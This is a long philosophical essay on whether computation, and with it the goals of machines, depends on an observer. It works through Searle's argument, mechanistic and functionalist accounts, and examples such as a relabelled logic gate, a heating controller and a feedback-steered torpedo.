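When g is AND, g′ is OR, by De Morgan's law. Reinterpreting the gate in this way doesn't change its behaviour. Schweizer makes this point against Chalmers, saying that the reinterpretation alters no causal or counterfactual feature of the device.

So the weak version of premise 1 is right about "AND" and "OR", but the choice is narrow. Sixteen functions take two binary digits to one. The gate can compute only two of them if we use the same labelling for all the wires, and only eight if we label each of the three wires separately. No labelling makes the gate give 1 exactly when its inputs differ.

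Some descriptions of what a circuit computes stay the same when the labels 0 and 1 are exchanged. An inverter's output is high when its input is low and low when its input is high, so it computes NOT under either labelling. A full adder, a small circuit that adds three binary digits and gives a sum digit and a carry digit, also adds under either labelling. Given 1, 1 and 0, it gives the sum digit 0 and the carry digit 1, which together stand for two. When the labels are exchanged, the inputs become 0, 0 and 1, the sum digit becomes 1 and the carry digit becomes 0, which is correct because 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. The circuit still adds correctly for all eight possible inputs, even though the gates inside it that we called AND gates are now OR gates.

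Bishop and his co-author S. J. Nasuto, who use the gate as evidence that computation depends on an observer, concede in a footnote that more complex logical systems have fewer consistent readings. They insist that a system's computational properties still depend on the logic values somebody has chosen. But reversing those values doesn't change whether the adder adds. This refutes them only in part, because we must still say which wires are the inputs, which output is the carry, and that the digits stand for numbers.

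### Describing the gate without 0 and 1

According to Dewhurst, in *Rejecting the Received View*, the gate computes something even before anybody chooses a labelling. It computes the pattern in the left-hand column, which we can state in volts, and the names AND and OR apply only once we attach labels. Dewhurst is defending the mechanistic account of computation, which the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini developed. On this account, a computer is a mechanism that manipulates strings of digits. A digit here is a kind of physical state rather than a number, and two states are digits of the same kind if the mechanism's parts process them in the same way. If 4.9 volts and 5.1 volts always have the same effect on the gate's output, they are the same digit, however we label them.

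Dewhurst uses this to separate computing from representing. A computer that plays chess and another that predicts share prices could have identical internal workings. We would use them and read their outputs differently, but Dewhurst says they perform the same computation. He also borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A vending machine built for American quarters also accepts Panamanian quarter-balboas, which have the same size, shape and weight. Either coin switches on the same internal state. Whether that state represents a quarter or a balboa depends on facts outside the machine, such as which country it is in. Dewhurst concludes that what the state represents is relative to an observer, although the switching is not.

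Computer scientists say that certain chips contain AND gates, and Dewhurst's answer requires him to hold that this description adds something that is not part of the computation itself. Searle could also object that a table of voltages is only physics, and that Dewhurst has kept the word "computation" while giving up the symbols. But Dewhurst's digits are more abstract than particular voltages, because the same arrangement of digits and processors could occur in a machine that runs on marbles.

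Piccinini's account is more specific about which mechanisms are computers. In *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?*, Coelho Mollo sets out a version of it with four conditions. First, the system manipulates vehicles according to a rule that is sensitive only to how the vehicles can vary, not to what they are made of. Second, the vehicles are parts of a mechanism that has a purpose. Third, the manipulation happens inside that mechanism. Fourth, performing such manipulations is one of the mechanism's purposes, or teleological functions.

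The condition on vehicles makes computation medium-independent. A digital computer needs parts that settle into two distinguishable classes of states, and these can be ranges of voltage or the presence and absence of beer tins. An account of digestion, by contrast, has to mention particular enzymes and proteins. The condition on purpose excludes systems that we can model on a computer but that don't compute themselves. Meteorologists compute what the weather will do, but Coelho Mollo denies that the weather computes anything. Weather has to consist of certain gases, and it has no purpose that it could fail to fulfil.

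Purposes also make it possible to say that a computer has made a mistake. If someone presses the "a" key on a faulty laptop and an "s" appears, the laptop has computed the wrong function. In another argument, Schweizer imagines a device that adds 50,000 pairs of numbers correctly and then, because of a hidden fault, gives some wrong sums. The device could be described as adding badly or as computing some other function perfectly. A mechanist can answer that it is adding badly if its purpose is to add. Schweizer replies that the purpose depends on the observer, and he says the same of the purposes biologists find in organs, since natural selection chooses nothing.

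His reply has some force for artefacts. Coelho Mollo allows that an artefact's purpose may depend partly on the intentions of its designers and users, but says the purpose is no less objective for that, since there is a fact about what those intentions were. That fact makes statements about the purpose epistemically objective, in Searle's sense, just as statements about a banknote's value are, and Searle never denied this. If a calculator computes only because people meant it to, then computation in calculators is observer-relative on this account too, but it depends on people through the calculator's purpose rather than through labels.

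Dewhurst later dropped the teleological condition, according to Coelho Mollo's critique. He now holds that a mechanism has the function of computing only relative to an explanatory perspective. Its physical structure limits which computations we can ascribe to it from any perspective, but Dewhurst accepts that nearly everything will compute something. Coelho Mollo objects that scientists' perspectives are much more demanding than one person's whim, because they include methods, standards and things to explain. From such a perspective, the lamp would not count as a computer, because describing it as one explains nothing. Coelho Mollo still prefers an account based on real purposes, and admits that it is vulnerable if nobody can give a satisfactory theory of them. Whether purposes depend on an observer is a problem for goals as well as computation.

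We can avoid the problem if we ask only whether a mechanism's digits are real, and not whether the mechanism is *for* computing. We can answer that with Dewhurst's original test of how the parts process their inputs, which doesn't require the mechanism to have a purpose.

### Where to draw the lines between states

That test assumes that we can work out how to sort the mechanism's states from its behaviour, but sometimes the behaviour fits more than one sorting. Shagrir has argued that one physical system can implement several automata at once. For example, a gate with three voltage bands might output high when both inputs are high, low when both are low, and middle in all other cases. If we count low and middle as 0 and high as 1, the gate computes AND. If we count only low as 0, and middle and high as 1, it computes OR. High is 1 in both readings, so they differ in how they group the voltages,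 not just in which group is labelled 0 or 1.

Shuqin Ma and Ryota Kanai examine such choices in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026). They write about consciousness, but their analysis applies to computation generally. They divide the work of identifying what a system computes into three kinds, which they call tiers.

The lowest tier is the choice of labels, such as 0 and 1 or the names of notes. Ma and Kanai grant that this choice is arbitrary and depends entirely on an interpreter.

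The middle tier is the choice of a partition. An investigator has to decide where the system ends, which variables describe its states, and which interventions to consider. For example, neuroscientists can describe a group of brain cells by their firing rates or by the voltages across their membranes. These are choices too, but Ma and Kanai say they can be wrong. Unlike a labelling, a partition can fail because it predicts that changing one variable will change another and experiments show no such effect.

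The highest tier concerns grain, meaning how finely or coarsely to divide the states once a partition is in place. Ma and Kanai think the system's own dynamics can determine the grain. One measure they mention is effective information, which the neuroscientist Erik Hoel developed. To calculate it, we put the system into each of its states equally often and measure, in bits, how much we can learn from its next state about the state we put it in.

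Suppose that a system has four states. From each of w, x and y it moves at random to one of w, x and y, with equal chances, and from z it always stays in z. Picking one of four states involves 2 bits of information. If the next state is z, we know that we started with z. If it is any of the others, which happens three times in four, we could have started with any of three states, and log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, remain unknown. So the effective information is

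2 − ¾ × 1.58 ≈ 0.81 bits.

If we treat w, x and y as one state, the system has two states, each of which always leads back to itself. We can therefore infer the starting state from the next one with certainty. The effective information is 1 bit, more than before. By this measure, the coarser description is the right one, and two observers who calculate correctly will agree on it, whatever they call the states.

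The calculation began, however, with four given states. Ma and Kanai accept that someone who had divided the system differently at the outset might have got another result. They say the answer about grain is independent of observers only if the partition is sound, and they offer no rule by which a system would select its own partition. They also accept that somebody has to choose the measure, and that different measures can favour different grains in the same system. They have therefore not shown that computation is entirely independent of observers. They claim instead that the choices above the level of labels are like those in any other science, where evidence can count against them.

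Ma and Kanai's analysis helps with Lerchner's example of a melody that becomes a stream of share prices under a different interpretation. Every interpretation predicts the same voltages, even if we interfere with the device, so choosing between them only changes the labels. But Ma and Kanai object when Lerchner draws a conclusion about all computation from this example. A fixed series of voltages is one path, like the seven minutes of the rock, whereas a working computer has a whole space of possible paths. If a music player has a dial for choosing the musical key, turning it changes every later note. We can call those changes what we like, but we have to describe them somehow to explain what the player does.

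Against this, Lerchner holds that identifying a physical state as an internal state of a computation already labels it, and his defender might add that fixing the permitted interventions is just choosing another alphabet. Ma and Kanai reply that choosing an alphabet and fixing the interventions are tested differently. If two people disagree about whether high voltage is 1, no experiment on the gate will settle it, but if they disagree about whether raising one input changes the output when the other input is high, they can raise it and check the output.

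### Bishop and Nasuto on the choices that remain

In a paper also from 2026, Bishop and Nasuto criticize the mechanistic accounts from the opposite direction. They admit that such accounts constrain the descriptions we can give, and they call this a real advance. But they argue that even a description that fits well is still a description, and that somebody still has to choose the states, the boundaries and the mapping. They say evolution doesn't settle these choices any more than physics does, because the same organ with the same evolved role will fit several computational descriptions.

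One of their arguments proves too much. They point out that if two physically different machines perform the same computation, both belong to an abstract type, and they infer that a mapmaker has to say which machines belong to it. But physically different things often share a type. A steel ball and a wooden ball are both spherical, and an electric pump and a heart both move fluid. We may have invented these classes, but the balls would be round even if nobody classified them. If every such class needed a mapmaker in a sense that made its members observer-relative, hardly anything outside fundamental physics would be observer-independent, and Searle's own examples of mountains and photosynthesis would be in doubt.

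Schweizer offers a better way of treating computation as special. He accepts that whether something is a kidney doesn't depend on an observer, even though "kidney" isn't a term of fundamental physics, because we define kidneys by what they do to blood and waste. But the inputs of a computation are symbols, he says, and a physical thing is a symbol only by convention. This argument is convincing for AND and OR, but less convincing for digits, because the mechanists define a digit by what it does in the mechanism, much as we define a kidney by what it does in the body.

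Bishop and Nasuto describe a chess program whose output controls a strip of coloured lights in an art installation, with each lamp's colour depending on a piece. They conclude that no fact apart from the program's use settles what it is doing. Dewhurst gives almost the same example, with one machine used for chess and another for shares, but concludes that the computation is identical and only its use differs. They agree about everything that happens in the machines, but disagree about whether "what the program is doing" means its internal processing or what people do with the result.

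Their objection is stronger where it concerns boundaries. In the heating controller example, an engineer can choose whether the system includes the boiler or the air in the room. One who leaves out the air will describe a switch, while one who includes it will describe a loop in which warmth from the boiler returns to the sensor. Nothing about the copper and the air requires either description. Both engineers will still make the same predictions wherever their descriptions overlap, and if one of them leaves out a draughty chimney, the measured temperature will differ from that engineer's prediction.

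### What both sides can accept

People who think that computation depends on an observer do not claim that we choose how a machine responds. Schweizer says a stone will never pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to converse like a person, because the stone lacks the causal powers to produce sentences. He also says our computers work because we skillfully manipulate physical materials. Bishop and Nasuto describe 5 volts in a circuit as a physical signal that produces a definite response in a suitable system. Lerchner, too, treats a transistor settling at 5 volts as plain physics.

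On the other side, Dewhurst concedes that whether a gate computes AND or OR depends on the observer, and Ma and Kanai concede that all labels do. Both sides can therefore agree that we choose labels, and that we don't choose how a system responds to interventions in the same way. We do choose which interventions to try and which effects to measure. But when we raise one input of the gate while the other is high, the output goes high whether or not we want it to.

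Premise 1 is true if computing means carrying out a function on symbols such as 0 and 1, or on whatever they stand for. If computing means having states that depend on one another and on inputs in a certain pattern, the premise is false, or true only in the sense that every scientific description depends on somebody's choice of what to describe. Searle could correctly keep the word "computation" for the labelled function, but he would then have to explain why a machine's goals should depend on the labels and not on the machine's responses, since the gate would switch a boiler on in the same conditions whether we called it AND or OR.

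## What does the causal work when a machine acts

Premise 2 is that a computer has goals and intelligence only by virtue of computing. Premise 3 is that whatever holds only by virtue of something observer-relative is itself observer-relative. We can test these premises by building the two-input gate into the heating controller and seeing what happens when somebody changes the labels.

### Relabelling the controller

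Suppose that the gate replaces the relay. A sensor puts 5 volts on the first input wire when the room is below 18 °C, and 0 volts otherwise. Another sensor puts 5 volts on the second wire when someone is at home. The output is at 5 volts only when both inputs are, and 5 volts on the output fires the boiler. (This simplified version stops heating as soon as the room reaches 18 °C.)

On a January evening the room is at 16 °C and the owner is at home. Both inputs are high, so the output goes high and the boiler fires. The manual labels high as 1, so it describes an AND gate that runs the boiler if the room is cold and someone is at home.

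Then the manufacturer issues a new manual, in which low voltage counts as 1. A 1 on the first wire now means that the room is warm enough, a 1 on the second means that the house is empty, and a 1 on the output means that the boiler is off. The new manual describes an OR gate, with the boiler off if the room is warm enough OR the house is empty. This is the old rule restated for when the boiler is off instead of when it runs. Both input wires are still at 5 volts, the boiler still fires, and the room warms up exactly as before.

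The result is the same for any machine. What a circuit does next depends on its present physical state and on what reaches it from outside, not on the mapping f that pairs physical states with symbols. If we change f and leave the circuit alone, every physical effect stays the same, and so does any outcome made up of those effects.

Labels can still have effects through the people who read them. A fitter confused by the new manual might install a sensor that gives 5 volts when the room is warm, and the heating would then stay off in cold weather. But the room would be cold because the fitter had changed the wiring, and the manual would have had no effect on the temperature if nobody had acted on it.

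This makes it hard to keep both premise 1 and premise 2. If "computing" means carrying out a labelled function such as AND, premise 1 is true, but premise 2 then makes the controller's goal consist in something that doesn't affect whether the room gets warm or what the boiler does when someone opens a window. Anyone who thinks goals have to do with such things will reject premise 2. If "computing" means the pattern in which the voltages depend on one another, premise 2 is more plausible, but premise 1 is false or trivial. Premise 3 may well be correct about things that consist in something observer-relative, but it doesn't apply to the warmth of the room, which doesn't consist in a label.

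Bishop and Nasuto come close to granting this in their reply to the philosopher Ron Chrisley. He suggests that computation might be an essential part of one combination of ingredients that produces consciousness, even if other combinations do without it. In the same way, a McLaren can be part of what wins a Grand Prix, although a Ferrari can win one too. Bishop and Nasuto answer that a physical car, a driver and a team win the race, and the description "McLaren" does not. In their view, the physical processes cause the result and the computational description contributes nothing. If so, physical processes also cause the heating when a machine heats a room, and the heating need not depend on an observer even if the computational description does.

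### Searle on the causal powers of syntax

In the second half of his 1990 address, Searle argued that 0s and 1s have no causal powers because they exist only for an observer. In his view, a running program has only the causal powers of the material that runs it, and nothing happens at a separate "program level". He used this argument against cognitivists, who had promised to explain thought by its causes, as the germ theory explains disease. If symbols cause nothing, then we cannot explain what causes thought by identifying the brain's program.

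Searle saw a difficulty for his own view. People often explain what a computer does by mentioning its program, as when they say that pressing a key had a certain result because the machine was running the text editor vi and not emacs. He thought that such explanations indicate that some unspecified cause is producing a regular pattern, which lets us predict later stages from earlier ones, and that they also refer indirectly to the programmer's intentions. He compared them to saying that a book begins with a remark about happy families, and has no long passages about a group of brothers, because it is *Anna Karenina* and not *The Brothers Karamazov*.

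Unlike a printed novel, a computer responds to its user. Loading vi puts the computer's memory cells into certain physical states, which help to determine what happens when someone presses a key. Loading emacs puts the cells into different states, and the same key has a different result. An engineer could establish this by experiment without knowing who wrote either program or why. The explanation "because it is running vi" therefore refers indirectly to a physical arrangement that affects what the computer does.

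According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several of Searle's critics raise the related objection that a computer running a program is not "syntax alone". Dennett points out that a program lying on a shelf cannot cause even a simple addition. Chalmers parodies Searle's argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. Searle could correctly reply that flour and heat, not the recipe, make the cake crumbly, but that is no reason to doubt that the cake exists.

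His claim is stronger against the explanations of the brain that he was attacking. He wrote the address on a word processor, which he said simulates a typewriter better than any AI program he knew of simulates a brain, yet nobody concludes that typewriters work by running word-processing programs. He also mentioned a well-known 1959 study of the frog's visual system, which describes how particular nerve fibres respond when an edge moves into view. He had never heard anyone complain that the study should have included a search for the frog's program. These are good reasons not to infer how a brain works from a program that imitates it. They don't carry over to a machine that engineers built to run the program, because there we already know what the memory cells do.

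### Acting because of a voltage and acting for a reason

Lerchner makes a similar point by distinguishing vehicle causality, in which a physical state such as a voltage causes an effect, from content causality, in which what the state stands for would cause it. He says that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because something hurts, and that the machine would perform the same operations even if its symbols referred to nothing.

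We can check this on the controller by disconnecting the temperature sensor and attaching a 5-volt battery to its wire while the room is at 25 °C and the owner is at home. The boiler fires although the room is hot, so the gate must be responding to the voltage, whatever produced it.

The test threatens the claim that a machine acts for a reason, though not the claim that it has effects, since the voltage does fire the boiler. Suppose the owner lights a fire because she believes the room is cold. Her belief explains her action, and if she had thought the room was warm, she would not have lit the fire. We seem to give the same kind of explanation when we say that the controller fired the boiler because the room was cold. But if only the voltage matters, "cold" may be just our interpretation of it, and the machine may act for a reason only in the sense that water runs downhill for a reason.

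One reply is that the same reasoning applies to brains. A neuron fires when the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, whatever its firing is about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that brains work by manipulating the concentrations of chemicals that mean nothing in themselves, so if Searle's reasoning were sound, brains could not understand anything either. The experiment with the battery also has a human counterpart. Menthol activates the nerve endings that respond to cold, so it can make a person's skin feel cool in a hot room.

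The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed this worry into what philosophers call the exclusion problem. Applied to the owner, who reaches for the matches because she believes that the room is cold, it runs as follows:

1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. That her belief is about the cold is not a physical property of her brain.
3. The movement of her arm does not have two separate sufficient causes, as a death might if two bullets struck at once.

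Therefore, what her belief is about does not make her arm move.

Few people can accept this conclusion about themselves, so most look for a mistake in the premises. Lerchner accepts the first premise, which Kim called the causal closure of the physical, and applies it to experience. Saying "I am in pain" moves air. He argues that if the pain causes the words, it must have physical power, so experience must be a physical state of the organism. In effect, he denies the second premise for experience.

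Kim denied it for beliefs and desires. He thought we can define these by their causal roles and identify each with the physical state that fills the role, though he doubted we can do the same for the felt quality of experience. On his view, the owner's belief does move her arm, because it is a state of her brain. A machine's internal state that filled the same role would cause its effects in the same way, so for beliefs and goals, the contrast between vehicle and content would not separate brains from machines. The controller's voltage is much too simple to fill the role of a belief, but a more complicated machine might have a state that could.

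The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to show that content has a causal role of its own. He granted that meaning often has no causal effect. When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the meaning of the words she is singing plays no part. But he distinguished what triggers a piece of behaviour from what explains why the mechanism is built as it is. In the controller, a rise in voltage on a wire triggers the boiler. The fitter connected that wire to the boiler rather than to a fan because its voltage rises when the room is cold. What a state indicates can therefore help explain why it has its effects, even though the voltage alone triggers them on each occasion.

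This answer has two limits. A follower of Kim could say that it explains how the wiring came about, but that the voltage alone makes the boiler fire today. And the explanation of the controller's wiring depends on the fitter, who knew what the sensor indicated, so the reason was the fitter's. Learning might remove the second limit, because an animal's nerve connections can change as a result of what a signal has regularly occurred with, without any designer knowing about that link. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Dretske agreed with Searle that adding machines do not literally add, but that Dretske's account would apparently let artificial systems have real content if they acquired the right history by learning.

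### Why Searle and Lerchner treat brains differently

Searle rejects the comparison with neurons because he thinks nobody has to assign content to a brain. When he sees a car coming towards him, light strikes his retina and sets off a series of electrochemical reactions that produce a visual experience, an event as concrete as a hurricane or the digestion of a meal. A standard computer model of vision takes in data about the light and eventually prints the sentence "There is a car coming toward me". Unlike the experience, the sentence means something only if somebody reads it. Similarly, he says that when a person does long division, the conscious effort is one of the causes of the answer.

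Searle chose a printed sentence as the machine's output, which suits his case. But a pedestrian who sees a car also steps out of the way, and engineers can connect a vision system to brakes instead of a printer, which work without anyone reading anything. So the example supports the claim that a visual experience differs from a printed sentence, but it does not show that what a machine does in response to light depends on a reader.

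Lerchner argues from biology. He says that an organism's concepts are physical states of the organism that formed them, and that its experience comes from its metabolism, the chemistry that keeps it alive. He compares the brain with the heart. A mechanical heart pumps blood, but a living one also releases hormones, helps control metabolism and exchanges signals with the nervous system. Patients with mechanical hearts often suffer because the device does none of this. Neurons also do more than pass on electrical signals, so a chip that copied only the signals would leave out most of the neuron. Bishop and Nasuto add that ATP, the molecule that powers a neuron's firing, also carries signals between cells and breaks down into a substance that damps firing over longer periods. A neuron's response therefore depends on the energy it has already used as well as on its present inputs.

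Neurons are very different from transistors, but which differences matter depends on what we want to explain. A mechanical heart pumps blood, even if it doesn't do everything a living heart does. Similarly, a machine without a metabolism might lack experience but still steer towards an outcome and correct its course. To show that such a machine could not have a goal, Lerchner would also have to argue that goals require experience or metabolism.

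Bishop and Nasuto offer one experiment as evidence. Nasuto and his colleagues built a mobile robot controlled by living rat neurons grown on an array of electrodes. The neurons received signals from the robot's surroundings and sent commands to its motors, but the system showed no sign of agency or understanding. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that nerve tissue is not enough without the metabolism of a whole organism. However, the culture also lacked the structure of a rat's brain, so we cannot tell from the experiment which absence mattered.

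### Simulated storms, sums and chess moves

Searle wrote in 1980 that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched, or a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood. Lerchner's example is a graphics processor that simulates photosynthesis. It may track the conversion of water and carbon dioxide correctly, but it will not make any glucose. Bishop and Nasuto turn this into a general test, under which only the relevant physical process counts as the real thing and anything else is a model of it.

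The test works well when the result is a physical product. Rain is water and photosynthesis produces glucose, so a process that yields neither substance is not rain or photosynthesis, however exactly it follows the equations. Heat is also a physical product, and a computer model of the boiler would warm the room only with the waste heat from its chips.

Calculations differ from storms because their results are formal. A computer that simulates an accountant adding up a column of figures arrives at the same total as the accountant, with nothing missing. Similarly, Searle's word processor only simulated a typewriter, but the text he wrote on it was real.

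Searle and Dretske would say that the machine only produces figures and we do the adding. Premise 3 applies here, because whether the displayed sum is correct depends partly on how people read numerals. But the same is true of the figures the accountant writes on paper. Searle's real objection must be that the accountant also means something by her figures, and the correctness of the total isn't evidence for or against that.

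In 1948, Turing described a "paper machine" for chess, a set of instructions in ordinary English that a person could follow without knowing the game. The operator might write "N–QB7" on a slip of paper with no idea that it is a move. If it is legal, and the opponent accepts it and loses a queen, it is hard to deny that a move has taken place. Moves exist only because people play chess, and in that sense they are observer-relative, but so are a grandmaster's. They also don't depend on the labels inside a chess computer, since the computer would still output "N–QB7" if somebody swapped 0 and 1 throughout the machine. The legality of the move does not settle whether anything in the room was trying to win.

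Other results are acts in the world, and for these the difference between simulating and doing can lie entirely outside the computer. On a test bench, an engineer simulates heating by connecting the controller's gate to a lamp marked "boiler" and setting the inputs by hand. In the house, the same gate with the same voltages heats a room. Similarly, if a weather model's forecast opens a sluice before heavy rain, the water behind the sluice really goes down, even though, as Lerchner rightly says, connecting the model to live sensors does not turn it into the atmosphere.

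The comparison with storms does not settle whether a machine can learn. Bishop and Nasuto describe *Stentor coeruleus*, a single-celled organism without a nervous system. When prodded repeatedly, it gradually becomes less likely to contract, and this change is reversible. Researchers have traced the change to calcium signals and chemical changes in receptors on the cell's surface. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that the learning simply is this chemistry and involves no computation. Yet they allow that other processes may constitute learning in other organisms. If so, something must make all these processes cases of learning, plausibly the lasting change in response that repetition produces. A machine could change in that way too. Whether it would then be learning, or only behaving as if it were, depends on what we mean by "learning".

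### Giving the computer a body

The brake and sluice examples resemble the robot reply, an early response to the Chinese Room. Its defenders grant that a computer shut in a room does not know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" means. They argue that people know what hamburgers are because they have seen, made and eaten them, and that a computer with cameras, wheels and arms might learn in the same way and attach meanings to its symbols.

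Searle answered that anyone who makes this reply already concedes that thinking is more than manipulating symbols. He also thought that adding a body would not produce understanding. He imagined that the man in the room receives a stream of digits on a paper tape as well as the Chinese characters. The digits come from a video camera, and some of the symbols he hands out drive motors, but he doesn't know this. The camera gives him more symbols to process, but he still doesn't know what any of them mean.

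The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a man in a robot's head may be the wrong kind of causal link between the robot and the world, and it does not follow that every link would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a giant robot that smashes much of Tokyo while Searle, inside it, obliviously follows the instructions in his notebooks. He would not be guilty of the destruction, because he would not be the agent who caused it. The robot would do the same damage whatever he understood, so his ignorance is poor evidence about what the whole machine is doing, although this does not prove that the robot is an agent.

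Lerchner gives a version of Searle's answer that divides a robot's operation into three stages. First, sensors turn heat or light into voltages, and a converter that people have calibrated turns the voltages into numbers. A program then manipulates the numbers. Finally, motors turn the results back into physical force. Lerchner argues that the middle stage could not produce a subject with experiences, because it only manipulates symbols that people have defined. He calls the belief that it could the transduction fallacy. He says the same holds for robots in which a single neural network goes directly from raw sensor readings to motor commands, because the chips still work with numbers in a format that people chose.

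When a program's output closes a robot's gripper around a coffee cup, Lerchner would say that voltages close the gripper, not symbols, and the relabelled controller suggests that he is right. But the voltages depend on one another in the way the program prescribes, and the gripper closes on the cup rather than the air beside it because of that dependence. If someone moves the cup, the camera's signals change and the arm follows. The middle one of Lerchner's three stages is therefore a physical process that affects the cup, even if it is called symbol manipulation. This does not show that the robot experiences anything.

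Bishop and Nasuto accept that the behaviour of what they call "tin-can robots" is real, as are its effects, but they deny that the robots have understanding or agency. They argue that an animal has a stake in what happens to it because it has to keep itself alive, whereas a robot has no interest in its own continued existence. They would have to defend this claim about what agency requires even if 0s and 1s were as much a part of physics as mass.

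## Functional accounts of what a goal is

Functionalists define a goal by the part it plays in producing and correcting behaviour, so that we can find out whether a machine has one by studying what the machine does and what causes it to do so. They disagree with Bishop and Nasuto, who hold that an agent needs a stake in its own survival, and with Searle, who holds that real motivation needs consciousness. Functionalists have proposed several definitions of a goal, which differ on which things have goals.

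### States of a program and causes of behaviour

The argument about observers is most damaging to machine functionalism, which Putnam defended in 1967. On this view, a creature's psychological state is a state of the Turing machine that describes the creature. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* explains that the state's position in the machine table determines which psychological state it is. The table lists rules that give the next state and the output for each state and input. The physical system's states must fit this table, but the view doesn't require the system to have any particular causal organisation.

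A machine functionalist might say that wanting warmth is being in state 1 of the heating controller's two-state machine, the state that "cold" leads to and "hot" ends. Swapping the names 0 and 1 would not matter, because the want would still be whichever state "cold" leads to. But if we can group physical states into machine states however we like, Putnam's rock wants warmth in every minute that we map to state 1, and stops wanting it when we choose another mapping. The want would then be observer-relative, as Searle's argument implies. Chalmers's stricter requirement excludes the rock, but only by adding the causal organisation that the machine table left out.

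Causal-role functionalism starts from that organisation. On this view, a state is a belief, desire or goal because of its causes, its effects and its relations to other states. In 1972 the philosopher David Lewis showed how to write such a definition without using any mental words. We collect the ordinary truths about how a desire for warmth is connected with cold rooms, beliefs and actions, and replace each mental term with a variable. A very short version would be:

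there are states x and y such that a cold room tends to cause x, the sight of matches tends to cause y, x and y together tend to cause the lighting of a fire, and a warm room tends to end x.

Whatever fills the place of x is the desire for warmth, and whatever fills y is the belief that there are matches to hand. A realistic version would be far longer because it would have to cover other responses to cold, such as putting on a jumper. Defining both states at once avoids the circularity of explaining desires by beliefs and beliefs by desires. The sentence refers to causes and effects but not to symbols or a mapping, so a causal-role functionalist can grant that every label depends on an observer.

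The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr held that a process is goal-directed if an evolved program, mainly in the organism's DNA, guides it to an endpoint. If "program" means instructions written in symbols, Searle's objection applies to this definition too. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, doubts the definition because genes respond so much to their surroundings that "program" is at best a metaphor. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel objected that it would also cover the knee-jerk reflex, which has no goal. The next four accounts don't rely on programs.

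### Feedback

The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed the oldest of these accounts. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that their essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) consider only how an object's output relates to its input, not what the object is made of. They call behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes directly from outside, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. A torpedo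 that seeks its target behaves purposefully. A clock does not, even though its maker had a purpose, because there is no final position towards which its hands move.

They then define teleological behaviour as purposeful behaviour under the control of negative feedback. Feedback is negative when the distance between the present state and the goal, the error, controls the behaviour in such a way that the error shrinks. For the torpedo, let e be the angle between its heading and the direction of the target. A simple steering rule would be:

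turning rate towards the target = k × e

If k is 0.5 per second and the target is 10 degrees to the left, the torpedo turns left at 5 degrees per second. When the error falls to 2 degrees, it turns at 1 degree per second. If the target changes course, e changes and so does the torpedo's rate of turn. A machine that corrects too strongly overshoots, then overshoots the other way, and swings more and more widely until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

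The best-known objection is that it is possible to seek something that does not exist. Feedback in this sense requires signals from the goal, but Okasha points out that a salmon may be swimming home to a stream that has dried up. A stream that no longer exists sends no signals and is at no distance from the fish. The natural repair is to say that the system compares the present state with a standard inside itself. The heating controller, for example, has its two thresholds built in, and it will run the boiler all winter even if the house is too draughty for the room ever to reach 18 °C. This changes the account, because we now have to look inside the system and explain what makes one of its states a standard for something else.

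As Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote it, the definition relies on something that exists only by interpretation, because it says purposeful behaviour "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. They admitted that these words were vague, but argued that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact, since a person who lifts a glass chooses the result and leaves the muscles to follow. That argument applies to people but not to torpedoes. However, the part of the definition about feedback doesn't need the words "may be interpreted". An engineer can move the target and measure whether the torpedo turns towards it, and we can define the goal as the condition in which the error is zero.

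### Persistence and plasticity

Other writers tried to describe goal-directed behaviour in more general terms. Montévil (2017), in *Philosophical accounts of biological functions*, distinguishes the behaviourist accounts by Gerd Sommerhoff and Richard Braithwaite from Nagel's, which refers to mechanisms. In Nagel's account, behaviour is plastic if the system can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting points. It is persistent if the system adjusts, within limits, when something threatens to keep it from the goal.

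The standard example is the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. After the animal drinks, the kidneys remove water from the blood faster. After it sweats, they remove less, and the muscles release more water into the blood. The level returns to about 90 per cent from either direction, so the process is plastic and persistent.

But so is the behaviour of a marble in a bowl. It rolls back when pushed in any direction, but hardly anybody thinks it has the goal of lying at the bottom. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring the variables that govern the system to be independent, so that the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, tries six versions of this repair and rejects them all. For example, two independent variables govern a pendulum that hangs from a rubber band, because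 gravity pulls on the weight and the air temperature changes the length of the band. If we require two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum swinging above a magnet has them. If we also require the forces to be coordinated, we exclude the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the blood and not to each other.

Nagel later proposed that the system's own structure must produce the balance between disturbance and correction. His example was a steam engine with a Watt governor, a device whose spinning arms spread as the engine speeds up, reducing the supply of steam. If we detach the governor, no law of nature connects the spread of its arms with the speed of the engine. Bedau answers that the same is true of the marble, which no longer rolls back if we smash the bowl. Making a system more complex does not give it a goal either. Bedau's imagined pendulum, whose rubber band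 changes length with the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, has no more of a goal than a simple pendulum.

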